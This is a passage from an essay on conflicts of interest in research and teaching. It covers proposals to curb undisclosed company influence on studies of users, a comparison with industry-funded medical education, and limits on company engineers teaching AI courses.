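Courses can teach only the evidence researchers produce, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues want to change how they produce it. They point out that journals often waive the requirement for independent ethical approval when a company has experimented on its users, even in studies that tried to alter people's emotions or votes. They would end this exemption, and suggest registering studies in advance so that outsiders could see how many are never published. They also want journals to audit old papers for undisclosed ties, share a database of conflicts of interest, and retract papers whose authors failed to declare a conflict.

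Other proposals need government action. Governments could require companies to release internal research after a set period, or at least to list the experiments they have run. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that forced release could discourage companies from doing the research at all, which makes the list look like the better option. Another proposal is for independent boards, free of competing interests, to decide which academics can study private data in secure facilities like those for US census records. The European Union's Digital Services Act has laid the groundwork for compulsory access to data, though its effectiveness is still uncertain.

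They also want more public money, and an international panel on information technology modelled on the one for climate change. The *International AI Safety Report* already serves part of that purpose for AI, but its experts can't force companies to hand over records. The US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation during the four years of the Biden administration, while Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of Meta's money presumably went on products, so the comparison doesn't show how much it spent on research into harm. Still, public funders are unlikely to match what a large company can spend on studying its own users.

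### Would strict rules leave courses out of date?

Defenders of company teaching argue that strict rules would cut students off from the people who know the most. A medical industry group, the Coalition for Healthcare Communication (2012), gave a similar warning when company support for doctors' continuing education fell. It called the drop proof of "the folly of over-regulation" and said patients could be at risk. Doctors did not want to pay more for this education themselves, according to ACP's *Physicians wary of commercially supported CME, but loath to cut it* (2011).

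Doctors kept attending the courses. The number of activities fell by about a fifth between 2007 and 2010, but attendances rose, and by 2025 there were about 50% more activities than in 2007. Registration fees rose to $2.08 billion and now provide more than half of the income. These figures don't measure whether the teaching was as up to date as before.

Separation would be harder for AI courses than for medical ones. An independent lecturer in medicine can read the published trials of a new drug, whereas AI companies may never publish how they trained or tested a model. University departments also can't easily raise fees to pay for a replacement for a company's engineer. Clause 3.2 would still let that engineer teach research methods, which go out of date fastest, but it would stop her from telling students whether her employer's model was safe enough to sell. An independent teacher with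 access to the model and permission to publish could help them judge that themselves.
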